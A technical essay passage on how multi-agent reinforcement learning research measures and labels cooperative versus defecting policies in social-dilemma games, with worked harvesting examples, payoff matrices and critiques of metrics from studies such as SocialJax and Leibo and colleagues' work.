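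The amount of waste removed is also a poor measure of how clean a group keeps the river. Below saturation, waste arrives at an average of half a cell per step, so a group that holds pollution steady at 10% and a group that holds it at 35% both remove about 500 cells over 1,000 steps. If apple growth falls linearly to zero at 40% pollution, apples grow six times as fast for the group at 10%. SocialJax counts cleaned river tiles, and its results show a similar mismatch. Agents that shared part of their rewards cleaned about 107 tiles and earned a return of about 1,780, while agents with a fully common reward cleaned about 110 and earned about 970.

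The starting level is therefore a useful supplement. McKee and colleagues use a version they call behavioural preparedness, the number of unharvested apples an agent can see when it leaves to clean. An agent that leaves while apples are still in view is acting before a shortage. Agents trained to care more about others left to clean when more apples were in view, even after McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent went to clean.

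The measurement period must also be long enough for everyone to take their turn. Hughes and colleagues (2025) had groups of five people play Clean Up, and the groups whose members could recognise one another cleaned more and took turns more. In a short recording of such a group, the people who happened to be eating would look like free-riders.

### One policy's conduct and the group's outcome

Several of these measures describe the group's outcome rather than any one agent's behaviour. The clearest case is the number of apples left in Commons Harvest. Its exact equivalent in the two-harvester example is the long-run stock $1 - h_1 - h_2$, which is 0.5 whether both players harvest at 0.25 or one harvests at 0.5 and the other takes nothing.

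Measures of a group's outcome have their own uses. Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, characterise groups by efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The supplement to the 2018 Hughes paper gives formulas for the first three. For N agents with returns $R^1, \dots, R^N$ over an episode of T steps, they are

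$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right],$$

where $t^i$ is the average time at which agent i collects its rewards. U is the group's total reward per step. E is 1 when everyone earns the same and falls as the returns become more unequal. S is low when agents strip the map early and have nothing to collect later. In the two-harvester example with rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the players earn 0.10 and 0.15 a step in the long run, so U is 0.25 and E is 0.9. Neither number identifies the greedier player.

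A population can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. In HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues found that purely selfish populations had an equality score of 0.90, because everyone did about equally badly, but a low collective return of about 588. Purely altruistic populations earned about 1,553, but their equality score was only 0.29 because most agents worked for the benefit of others while a few collected most of the apples. According to the 2018 supplement, no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives.

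SocialJax gives one metric per game, with Commons Harvest in three layouts, and the metrics differ in whose behaviour they reflect.

| Game | What Guo and colleagues count | What the number mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | coins of the agent's own colour that it collects | the agent's conduct |
| Commons Harvest | apples left on the map | the group's outcome |
| Clean Up | river tiles cleaned | conduct and cleaning skill |
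| Coop Mining | gold ore mined, which takes two to four agents | joint success |
| Mushrooms | blue mushrooms eaten, which reward everyone except the eater | the agent's conduct |
| Gift Refinement | tokens received from others | the partners' generosity |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "cooperate" resources collected | the agent's conduct |

Gift Refinement has the oddest measure for labelling single policies, because an agent's count rises when others give to it. The group's total count is a reasonable measure of how much giving took place. The measure in Coins, which counts the coins of its own colour that an agent collects, has a simpler defect. Taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward by 2, so a cooperator collects only its own colour. But an agent that takes every coin in reach also collects plenty of its own colour. Agents trained on their individual rewards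 scored about 101 on this metric and agents trained on a common reward about 164, a modest gap compared with their returns of 39 and 164. Dividing the count by all the coins the agent collected would measure how strongly it favours its own colour.

### Skill, opportunity and partners

Even a measure of one agent's conduct can mix its tendency to cooperate with other things, of which three are especially common.

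Skill is a confound because agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect, as well as which to do. An agent that removes little pollution may be free-riding, or it may be trying to clean with poor aim. Comparing attempts with results helps to separate the two. If an agent takes many cleaning actions inside the river but clears few cells, that suggests poor aim, provided there was waste to hit. A researcher can also make sure in advance that every agent has the skill. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained an agent alone in Clean Up, then used it as the starting point for their groups. All their agents therefore began with some ability to clean and harvest, so if one later stopped cleaning, inability would be a less likely explanation.

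Opportunities to cooperate vary between agents and between versions of a game. An agent in HarvestPatch that never comes across an endangered apple gets a perfect abstention score without ever having had to abstain. Dividing the number of abstentions by the number of opportunities, here the endangered apples within the agent's reach, corrects for this, and an agent that had no opportunities gets no score. In some versions of Clean Up, an agent that stays in the orchard while nobody else cleans has passed up an action that would have achieved nothing. Willis and colleagues note that pollution in the default seven-player version rises faster than one agent can remove it, and Guo and colleagues found that apples grow in their version only if at least three agents clean.

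The behaviour of partners affects almost every count. In the two-harvester example, a player with a fixed rate catches less when its partner takes more, so a measure based on catches would make the player look more restrained beside a greedy partner. In Coop Mining, an agent that begins to mine gold gets nothing if nobody joins in within a few steps, so a willing agent among unwilling ones has a count of zero.

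Clean Up has a subtler version of this problem. Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents to dislike earning more than others, and in these groups two agents ended up consistently doing large amounts of cleaning. By any measure of cleaning, the other three look like free-riders, yet they had been trained with the same aversion. Counting cleaning actions doesn't show whether they would have started to clean if those two had stopped. Removing the two cleaners and observing the other three would test this.

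Leibo and colleagues write their metric as a function $\alpha(\pi)$ of a policy alone. Since the count depends on the partners too, it is more accurate to write $\alpha(\pi, \rho)$, where $\rho$ stands for the partners' policies. A score for the policy alone then requires a fixed panel of K sets of partners, the same for every policy under test:

$$\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha(\pi, \rho_k).$$

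The average depends on which partners are on the panel, so a researcher has to report them. The average also hides conditional cooperators, which may score high with some partners and low with others. Reporting scores with cooperative and uncooperative partners separately reveals these conditional cooperators.

### Criteria for a measure

No measure suits every game, but the cases above suggest some tests that a researcher can apply before labelling any policy.

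1. With the partners and the starting state held fixed, the number should change when the policy's conduct changes. The number of wolves per capture meets this condition only partly, because a partner that follows closely can make every capture joint.
2. The denominator should count chances to cooperate or defect. Steps of shared play are a good choice for Gathering if the numerator covers the same steps. In Commons Harvest, the apples that an agent could have taken from a nearly empty patch are a better choice than all the steps of the episode.
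3. Trivial policies should not get the best score. It costs little to run an agent that stands still and one that acts at random. Standing still gives a perfect score for beam use and for abstention, so both measures need a companion, such as a minimum number of apples collected.
4. The measure should be independent of the returns if the researcher later wants to test whether the labelled policies produce a social dilemma. A metric built from the group's total reward would go a long way towards guaranteeing that "cooperators" do well together. Willis and colleagues do judge cooperation by group reward, because they find it hard to assess how far a single policy cooperates, but their aim is to estimate how much reward agents must share before they cooperate.
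5. A second reasonable measure should give a similar ranking. Where it doesn't, as with the two cleaners above, the researcher has to decide whether early action or the amount of waste removed matters more in that game, and should do so before seeing which choice gives the neater result.

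## Obtaining policies that differ in how cooperative they are

A behaviour metric can rank policies only if they behave differently, and repeating the same training may give little variety. For example, Guo and colleagues trained each agent on its own reward in the open version of Commons Harvest in SocialJax and got an average return of 67, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. Researchers who want both cooperators and defectors usually have to create them deliberately, mainly by changing the environment in which agents learn, changing the reward they learn from, mixing two finished policies, or writing policies by hand.

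### Changing the training environment

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents in many versions of Gathering and classified the policies as cooperative or defecting by the version they came from. They took cooperators from versions in which apples grew back quickly and a tagged agent soon returned to the game, and defectors from versions in which apples were scarce and a tagged agent stayed out for a long time. In Wolfpack, they took cooperators from versions with a large capture radius and a large bonus for joint captures, and defectors from versions where both were small.

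This procedure departs from the paper's own definition, which applies thresholds to a behaviour metric. The experiment labels each policy by its training condition, regardless of how the policy behaves. The two methods agree if every policy from the scarce versions is more aggressive than every policy from the abundant ones. The beam-use results make this plausible on average, since the differences between versions appeared early in training and mostly persisted over 40 million steps. But scarcity could still have produced a peaceful agent in some runs, and the experiment would count that agent as a defector. Counting each policy's shots before labelling it would catch such cases. Fixing the labels in advance does, however, prevent researchers from adjusting a threshold until a social dilemma appears.

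Labelling by training condition also requires knowing which condition makes agents defect, and this can differ between games. In the two-harvester example, let the stock grow by $g\,x(1-x)$ per step instead of $x(1-x)$, so that a lower $g$ means a poorer lake. The long-run stock is then $1 - (h_1 + h_2)/g$. If each player adjusts its rate until no change would increase its own long-run catch, player $i$'s best rate satisfies $2h_i + h_j = g$, so both players end up at $g/3$.

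In the original lake, where g = 1, selfish players settle at a rate of 1/3 and earn about 0.111 each per step. In a poorer lake with g = 0.75, they settle at 1/4. If two players from the poorer lake move to the original one and keep their rates, they earn 0.125 each per step, the most that two players with equal constant rates can earn there. Scarcity produced the more restrained policies, although all the players learned selfishly. A researcher who assumed from Gathering that scarcity produces defectors would mislabel both groups.

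Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) object to this approach on similar grounds in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*. They argue that it requires a perfect understanding of the environment beforehand, and that a researcher may be unable to modify the game.

The groups may also differ in skill as well as in aggression. An agent that learned among plentiful apples had little reason to practise aiming, so it may be peaceful because it never learned to shoot. Leibo and colleagues also estimated a separate payoff matrix for each combination of regrowth time and removal time, so some policies played in versions of the game they had not trained in. If a cooperator from an abundant version earns little in a scarce one, this may be partly because it is bad at finding scarce apples.

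A researcher can also change the learning algorithm instead of the game. Besides the discount factor and the size of the neural network, Leibo and colleagues varied how much past experience each agent stored and learned from. Agents that stored more defected less in both games. The researchers suggest that in Gathering the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim. In Wolfpack, it gave them more chances to learn to hunt together.

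### Changing the reward

Wang and colleagues leave the game as it is and change the reward during training. Agent i learns from

$$r_i' = r_i + a_{ij}\, r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward, $r_j$ is its partner's, and the "attitude" $a_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1. With an attitude of 0, the agent learns to maximise its own return. With an attitude of 1, it learns to maximise the sum of both returns.

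In the two-harvester example, the effect of the attitude can be calculated exactly. If both players have attitude a, player i maximises $(h_i + a h_j)(1 - h_i - h_j)$ in the long run. Its best rate satisfies $2h_i + (1+a)h_j = 1$, and two equal players settle at

$$h = \frac{1}{3 + a}.$$

| Attitude a | Rate of each player | Payoff of each player per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.122 |
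| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Neither the rate nor the payoff rises in proportion to the weight placed on the partner. An attitude of 0.5, which is half the full weight, moves the rate 57% of the way from the selfish value to the fully cooperative one and yields 82% of the possible gain in payoff.

In the last row, where a = 1, the condition for a best rate becomes $h_1 + h_2 = 1/2$, which any split of that total satisfies. Both players could harvest at 0.25, or one could harvest at 0.5 while the other takes nothing. The summed reward is the same, so training on it does not favor the even split. Two players that each learned a rate of 0.5 in separate training runs would empty the lake if a researcher paired them as "cooperators".

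Wang and colleagues faced a related problem in their own game, Apple-Pear. A blue agent and a red agent move around a grid that holds one apple and one pear, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step. The blue agent gets a reward of 1 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, and the red agent gets the reverse. If both reach a fruit together, each gets half of what it would have earned alone. A cooperative agent collects only the fruit it prefers, while a defecting agent takes either fruit whenever the reward exceeds the total penalty for the steps needed to reach it.

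For this game, Wang and colleagues trained both agents as a single learner that maximised a weighted sum of the two rewards. A larger weight on an agent's reward makes that agent greedier. If the weights sum to 1, the blue agent's weight is b, and we ignore the penalty for moving, the pear adds 0.5b to the sum when blue takes it and 1 − b when red does. Blue should therefore take the pear only if b is above 2/3. This is consistent with the weights they used. A weight of 0.5 for each agent produced their cooperative policies, and a weight of 0.75 on one agent produced its defecting policy. They avoided weights of 0 and 1 because an agent with zero weight contributes nothing to the sum and learns to avoid fruit altogether.

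A single learner chooses pairs of actions, so Wang and colleagues had to extract a separate policy for each agent by summing the probabilities over the partner's actions. Suppose the joint policy always sends one agent left and the other right, with both assignments equally likely. Each extracted policy goes left half the time, so when the two act independently, they choose the same side half the time. The agents can then get in each other's way, though they never collided in training and neither policy has become less cooperative.

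Wang and colleagues used two separate learners for their version of Gathering. An apple is worth 1 to either agent in this game, so a single learner might have given every apple to the agent with the larger weight. They took the defecting policy from agents with an attitude of 0 and the cooperative policy from agents with an attitude of 0.5.

The experiments in *SocialJax* confirm that behaviour can respond unevenly to the reward. Guo and colleagues gave agents a target "reward angle", a measure McKee and colleagues had used to describe how reward is divided between self and others. An agent loses reward when the actual division departs from its target. A target of 0° favours the agent itself, 45° an equal division, and 90° the others. The table shows returns for four of the games.

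| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

In Coins, almost all the improvement in returns occurs by 45°. In Commons Harvest, agents at 45° still earn slightly less than selfish ones, and in Gift Refinement little changes before the last step. An angle of 45° therefore corresponds to nearly full cooperation in Coins and to none in Commons Harvest, at least judging by returns.

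To obtain clear cases, Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on a common reward and defectors on individual rewards, the two ends of the range. Even a common reward doesn't ensure that each agent contributes because, as they point out, an agent that does nothing still receives the reward its teammates earn. Intermediate policies can come from reward exchange, in which agents give away a fixed share of their rewards.

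### Mixing two finished policies

Training a separate policy for every degree of cooperation seemed too expensive to Wang and colleagues, so they trained only two and mixed them. Given a cooperative policy $\pi^c$ and a defecting policy $\pi^d$, they define

$$\pi^{w} = w\,\pi^c + (1 - w)\,\pi^d,$$

and call the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, the policy's cooperation degree. The formula mixes action probabilities. If the cooperative policy never fires in some situation and the defecting one always does, the mixture with w = 0.7 fires there with probability 0.3.

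They tested the method by giving each agent a degree of cooperation from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 121 pairs, and letting the policies play each other. In both games, an agent earned more when it lowered its own degree against a fixed partner, but the total was higher when both degrees were high. Wang, Hao and colleagues give the ranges in *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a workshop version of the study.

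| Game | Reward of agent 1 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apple-Pear | 0.67 to 0.92 | 1.49 to 1.74 |
| Gathering | 35.5 to 118.1 | 151.1 to 157.0 |

In Gathering, one agent's reward more than triples across the grid, while the total varies by less than 4%. Tagging a rival mostly transfers apples from one agent to the other. If the extremes lie at the corners of the grid, as the reported pattern suggests, the payoffs are roughly R = 78.5, P = 75.5, T = 118 and S = 36. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each agent gains only about 3 from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, compared with about 40 from defecting against a cooperator.

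The tests support the ordering of the mixtures in these two games, but how the policies are mixed also affects the outcome. Suppose an agent gets two chances to hit a rival and must hit both times to tag it. The cooperative policy never fires, and the defecting policy always fires and hits. An agent that picks between the two policies with equal probability at every step tags the rival with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead makes that choice once, at the start of the episode, it tags the rival with probability 0.5. Both agents fire one shot on average, so they would score equally on a metric that counts shots, although the second tags its rival twice as often.

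| w | Expected shots | Chance of a tag, mixing at every step | Chance of a tag, one policy per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues mix the cooperative and defecting policies at every step. When defection takes several coordinated actions, this makes intermediate policies look more cooperative than expected from their weights, because a single peaceful step can interrupt an attack. If cooperation takes several coordinated actions, as waiting for a partner does in Wolfpack, they look less cooperative than expected.

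A mixture can also do things that neither component would. In a narrow corridor, a cooperative policy might stand aside and a defecting policy might push through first. An agent that switches between them at every step could hesitate in the entrance and block its partner for longer than either would. The corridor is therefore a possible exception to Wang and colleagues' statement that any mixture "should be" less cooperative than $\pi^c$ and more cooperative than $\pi^d$.

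They warn that cooperation degrees are only ordinal, meaning that they rank policies without measuring the distances between them. A policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. In the table above, the policy with w = 0.6 holds its fire twice as often as the one with w = 0.3, but with mixing at every step it spares its rival only about 1.6 times as often (with probability 0.84 against 0.51). Both ratios are correct, and the weights are no basis for choosing between them.

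### Recovering the degree from behaviour

Wang and colleagues wanted an agent that could recognise how cooperative its opponent was and respond in kind. They trained a detector, a neural network that takes a sequence of game states and outputs the probability that the opponent is using the cooperative policy. They trained it only on play by the two extreme policies, labelled 1 for $\pi^c$ and 0 for $\pi^d$. For Gathering, they collected 4,000 examples for each sequence length from 40 to 70 states, half from each policy. For Apple-Pear, sequences of only 3 to 8 states were needed.

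They then tested the detector on opponents with degrees from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It ranked them correctly, and its output rose almost linearly with w. The agent could therefore fit a line to convert the output into an estimated degree, with a separate line for each policy the agent itself might be using.

This is good evidence that the mixtures differ visibly and in the right order, but weaker evidence that the detector recognises cooperation in general, because the "true" degree in the test is the weight used to build the opponent. Wang and colleagues say that the main feature for detection in Gathering is how often an agent fires. A mixture of a frequent shooter and a rare shooter fires at an intermediate rate, so an intermediate output is expected. In the workshop version, they argue that the detector can also place policies that are not built from the two originals, but they report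 tests only on those two policies and mixtures of them. An agent that never fired but always reached the apples first would be a harder test.

In Apple-Pear, an agent that happens to be near its preferred fruit collects it whether it is cooperative or not, so the detector can mistake a defector in that position for a cooperator. This error helped the agents reach mutual cooperation. They responded to each other with slightly more cooperation than they detected, and pairs that both started as defectors became fully cooperative within a few episodes. Pairs in Gathering took longer. The estimates became less accurate the more often an opponent switched between cooperation and defection.

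### Writing policies by hand

The remaining option is to write the rule directly. Every policy in the two-harvester example is a script that specifies the harvesting rate. In a grid game, a scripted agent might walk to the nearest apple and never fire.

Gallego (2026) used exactly this script as a baseline in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, with ten agents following it. In Gathering, the agents earned a total reward of 1.29 per step, compared with 4.59 for the best policies in the study. They never attacked anyone, so they would get a perfect score for beam use, but they had no way to divide the apples among themselves. In Clean Up, the same script free-rides because it never cleans, and the group earned 0.10 per step, compared with 2.75 for the best policies. Its rewards came at step 16 on average in an episode of 1,000 steps. We can know in advance what a script will do, but whether that counts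 as cooperation still depends on the game.

Large language models wrote the better policies in that study, which were also scripts. Gallego asked the models for Python programs that would maximise the reward per agent, ran each program, and returned the results for three rounds of revision. In some runs the models received only the reward, while in others the same models also received measures such as equality and sustainability. The instructions were similar in both cases and did not ask for aggressive or peaceful policies. Gallego found elaborate combat routines in the programs written with reward feedback alone, while those written with the additional measures divided the map into territories and never attacked.

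These scripts are less realistic than they may appear, partly because they have access to the full state of the game, whereas agents in the original versions see only part of it. All ten agents also run the same program, so any revision changes all of them at once and no agent can gain by exploiting the others. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on Gallego's method, describes the resulting cooperation as an outcome of joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among self-interested agents. To learn how such a script fares against a defector, a researcher has to pair it with a different program.

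A hand-written defector can also be a baseline for other agents. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a greedy scripted policy, which eats apples as soon as it can, with eight language models that played a version of Commons Harvest with hidden rules. Every model earned more than the script, but only two did clearly better.

### Cost, realism and circular labels

| Method | Cost | Realism | What the label may merely restate |
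|---|---|---|---|
| Change the environment | a training run for each condition | ordinary selfish learners, perhaps tested in an unfamiliar version | that apples were scarce in training |
| Change the reward | a training run for each weight | plausible where agents care about each other | that the partner's reward counted |
| Mix two policies | two training runs, then almost nothing | low, since the agent may switch character at every step | the weight w |
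| Write a script | no training, but the author must understand the game | low if the script sees the full state | the author's idea of cooperation |

Training time is less of an obstacle than it was when Wang and colleagues chose to mix policies. SocialJax can run a billion training steps of Coins in under three hours on one graphics processor. The same training in Melting Pot, an older suite of games, takes about 150 or 1,300 hours, depending on the software. At SocialJax's rate, the 40 million steps that Leibo and colleagues used would take about seven minutes. With a fast simulator, a researcher can train eleven policies with different reward weights and avoid the side effects of mixing.

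Circular labels are harder to avoid. An extreme case is *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021), which uses a rowing game where players either paddle or flail. Agents received a bonus of 5 for rowing in their assigned style and a penalty of 5 for rowing in the other, and the study then calls paddlers cooperators and flailers defectors. It is not a finding that the cooperators paddle, since they were rewarded for it. However, the labels did not guarantee how much each style would earn. A player who joined three paddlers and two flailers earned about 800 by paddling and 490 by flailing.

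The same distinction applies to the other methods. An agent trained in scarcity does not necessarily shoot, so counting its shots can show that a label based on scarcity is wrong. A label based on the mixture weight w is harder to verify if the only check is a detector trained on the two policies in the mixture. Counting tags or shared fruit would be a more independent check.

A policy labelled cooperative with one set of partners may defect with another. In the *OpenSocialJax* experiments, Guo and colleagues found that five copies of the model Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard productive for much longer than teams of any other model. When a single copy played with four other models under the same prompts, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the less restrained teams. A researcher who relied on the first result to choose a cooperator for the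 mixed team would have chosen a policy that defected there.

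## Setting thresholds and testing the labels

A behaviour metric ranks policies, but it doesn't show where cooperation ends and defection begins. Leibo and colleagues draw that line with two thresholds. If $\alpha(\pi)$ measures how aggressive a policy is, then

$$\pi \in \Pi^C \iff \alpha(\pi) < \alpha_c, \qquad \pi \in \Pi^D \iff \alpha(\pi) > \alpha_d.$$

For example, if the thresholds in Gathering are 0.02 and 0.10 shots per step, an agent that fires at a rate of 0.01 is a cooperator, one that fires at 0.15 is a defector, and one that fires at 0.05 gets no label.

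Beam use doesn't determine those two numbers, but a researcher can test whether policies from the resulting groups face a social dilemma when they play each other. Garrido-Merchán describes such a dilemma as "not assumed but measured", because the payoffs come from playing a finite set of trained policies against each other.

### The procedure

1. Score every policy with the same panel of partners, then choose $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_d$ before looking at any payoffs.
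2. Sort the policies into cooperators and defectors, and set aside those in the middle.
3. Draw one cooperator and one defector for each player, and play all four pairings.
4. Repeat with new draws, averaging the returns for each pairing, until the averages stop changing. These averages are the estimates of R, P, S and T.
5. Check the four social dilemma inequalities.
6. Move the thresholds and repeat from step 2.

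Steps 3 and 4 follow Leibo and colleagues, who played each pairing for one episode per draw. The last step shows how much the result depends on the thresholds. Inequalities that hold over a wide range of thresholds are better evidence of a dilemma than inequalities that hold at only one setting, so a researcher should also report the settings where they fail.

Leaving policies between the two thresholds unlabelled keeps the two groups apart. With a single threshold of 0.30 in the two-harvester example, a player with a rate of 0.29 would be a cooperator and one with a rate of 0.31 would be a defector. P would exceed S by only 0.0018, compared with 0.0069 for rates of 0.25 and 1/3. The payoffs in that example are exact, but in a game with chance events, random variation can hide such a small gap.

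The number of episodes needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, and the true values of P and S differ by 1. After n independent episodes for each pairing, the estimated difference has a standard error of $10\sqrt{2/n}$. With 30 episodes this is about 2.6, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. With 800 episodes it is 0.5, half the size of the gap.

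### One lake, four matrices

In the two-harvester example, a player with rate $h_i$ earns $h_i(1 - h_1 - h_2)$ per step in the long run. The table shows what happens when each group contains a single rate.

| Cooperator's rate | Defector's rate | R | T | S | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.104 | 0.111 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.0875 | 0.080 | Chicken |
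| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 | neither greed nor fear |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.060 | 0.120 | fails R > P |

The lake is the same in every row, and only the labels change. With rates of 0.25 and 1/3, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Two players at 0.40 leave so few fish that each earns 0.08, and either could earn 0.0875 by dropping to 0.25. This removes fear but not greed, which makes the game Chicken. At 0.50, greed disappears too, because a player who doubles its rate from 0.25 against a cooperator also halves the stock and so catches the same amount as before.

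In the last row, the cooperators hold back too much. Two players at 0.10 leave the lake 80% full and earn 0.08 each, while the two players labeled defectors earn 0.12 each, close to the maximum of 0.125 each for two players harvesting at equal rates. The definition of $\Pi^C$ permits this mistake because it sets only an upper limit on aggression. A threshold of "below 0.28" would label players at 0.25 as cooperators, but it would also include players who never fish. Adding a lower limit on the harvesting rate would exclude those who never fish.

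The algebra shows exactly where the result changes. Let the cooperator's rate be c and the defector's rate d, with d > c. As long as neither pair of equals empties the lake,

$$R - P = (d-c)(2c + 2d - 1), \qquad 2R - (T+S) = (d-c)(3c + d - 1),$$

$$T - R = (d-c)(1 - 2c - d), \qquad P - S = (d-c)(1 - c - 2d).$$

R is always greater than S, because a cooperator catches more when its partner leaves more fish. If c is 0.25, the first two differences are positive for every d above 0.25. Greed requires d < 0.5 and fear requires d < 0.375. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when d is between 0.25 and 0.375, and Chicken when d is between 0.375 and 0.5. Moving the thresholds can change the result, but no pair of constant rates gives a Stag Hunt, because fear without greed would require d to be smaller than c.

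Real groups contain several policies, and averaging can hide their differences. Suppose the cooperators harvest at rates of 0.20 and 0.25 and the defectors at 0.35 and 0.50. If a researcher draws both players' policies at random and averages the returns, the payoffs are R = 0.123, T = 0.143, S = 0.078 and P = 0.058, which make the game Chicken. But each of the four pairings of a cooperative rate with a defecting rate gives a different result.

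| | Defector at 0.35 | Defector at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at 0.20 | fails 2R > T + S | Chicken |
| Cooperator at 0.25 | Prisoner's Dilemma | neither greed nor fear |

Only one of the four combinations is a game of Chicken, and two are not dilemmas. Researchers should therefore report both the average and the share of pairs that satisfy the inequalities.

### The matrices in Gathering and Wolfpack

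Leibo and colleagues kept the labels fixed and varied the game, estimating one payoff matrix for each setting of the environment. They plotted each matrix as a point, with fear (P − S) on the horizontal axis and greed (T − R) on the vertical axis. A matrix with both values positive is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the remaining inequalities hold.

In Gathering, most of the settings that produced a social dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed is the motive of having the apples to oneself. Fear is also a motive because P is larger than S. Leibo and colleagues explain that two defectors typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A cooperator facing a defector never gets that time, because it doesn't try to tag its rival.

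Wolfpack produced Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, the three classic dilemmas. In both games, some settings produced no dilemma, either because mutual cooperation yielded no more reward than mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear. These results rule out a dilemma only for the policies tested. The two-harvester example shows that a different pair of policies might reveal a conflict of interest in the same setting.

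### More than two players

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy as the number of players grows. With five players who each choose between two policies, there are 32 combinations, and each has five payoffs. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* reduces this by counting only how many players cooperate. In a group with $\ell$ cooperators, let $R_c(\ell)$ be the average payoff of the cooperators and $R_d(\ell)$ that of the defectors. A game with N players is then a sequential social dilemma if

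1. $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited by defectors.
3. There is fear, meaning $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for sufficiently small i, or greed, meaning the same inequality for sufficiently large i, or both.

The notation needs two small corrections. A group without cooperators has no cooperators' payoff to average, so $R_c(0)$ has to mean the payoff of a lone cooperator, which is $R_c(1)$. The third condition compares a defector with a cooperator in the same group, but it should compare what the same player would earn by defecting and by cooperating. If $\ell$ of the other players cooperate, a player gets $R_d(\ell)$ by defecting and $R_c(\ell + 1)$ by cooperating, since it then counts as a cooperator too. In the two-harvester example with rates of 0.25 and 0.50, the defector in a mixed pair earns 0.125 and the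 cooperator earns 0.0625, but the defector would also have earned 0.125 by cooperating.

The paper makes the correct comparison in its Schelling diagram, a graph named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate. One curve shows what an additional player earns by cooperating, and the other shows what it earns by defecting. There is fear if the defection curve is higher at the left end, and greed if it is higher at the right end.

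The following figures would produce such a diagram for an invented five-player version of the lake. Cooperators harvest at 0.10, so five of them leave the lake half full. Defectors harvest at 1/6, the rate five selfish players would settle on.

| Other players who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
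| 3 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.072 |

Both curves rise, since everyone benefits when others hold back. The defectors' curve is always higher, so the game has both greed and fear. Five cooperators nevertheless earn 0.050 each, compared with 0.028 each for five defectors.

The many-player conditions have no counterpart to the inequality 2R > T + S, so they would admit the earlier game (R = 3, T = 7, P = 1, S = 0) in which players do best by taking turns defecting. A researcher who wants to exclude such games should also plot the group's total payoff and check that it is highest when everyone cooperates.

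To draw the diagrams for Harvest and Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues changed the environment to force some agents to cooperate or defect, rather than sorting trained policies by a threshold. In Harvest, they prevented the cooperators from picking apples in areas where few were left. In Clean Up, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the other agents a small share in the group's reward to encourage cooperation. Both games passed the test. This method makes the labels very clear, and in Harvest the density at which picking becomes impossible acts as the threshold. But in Clean Up it compares agents that can clean with agents that can't, so it leaves out the free-rider that cleans only when the river is nearly full of waste.

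When players differ, each type also needs its own pair of curves, because an average over the types could hide a group with no reason to defect. *Fairness over Equality* plots separate curves for each type in its version of Commons Harvest, where some agents get more reward per apple than others. Defecting brought more reward than cooperating for both types.

The game may also vary between episodes. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues state the conditions separately for each configuration of map and hidden rules, and each configuration has its own sets of cooperative and defecting policies. Each of their two environments has more than 57 million possible sets of rules, so they can test only a small sample. A diagram averaged over several configurations could show a dilemma even if some of them contain none, just as the average over several harvesting rates did.

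### Labels from selfish and reward-sharing agents

Willis and colleagues used these diagrams to test three games from the Melting Pot suite. They trained agents with reward exchange, an arrangement in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n players, agent i receives

$$R_i' = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

An agent with s = 1 is purely selfish. With s = 1/n, every agent receives the same amount, so they all benefit when the group's total reward rises. The exchange redistributes rewards without changing that total.

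Willis and colleagues wanted to know how much of its reward an agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate. They call the largest such share the self-interest level, $s^*$. In the two-harvester example with rates of 0.25 and 1/3, a player facing a cooperator prefers to cooperate if

$$R > sT + (1-s)S,$$

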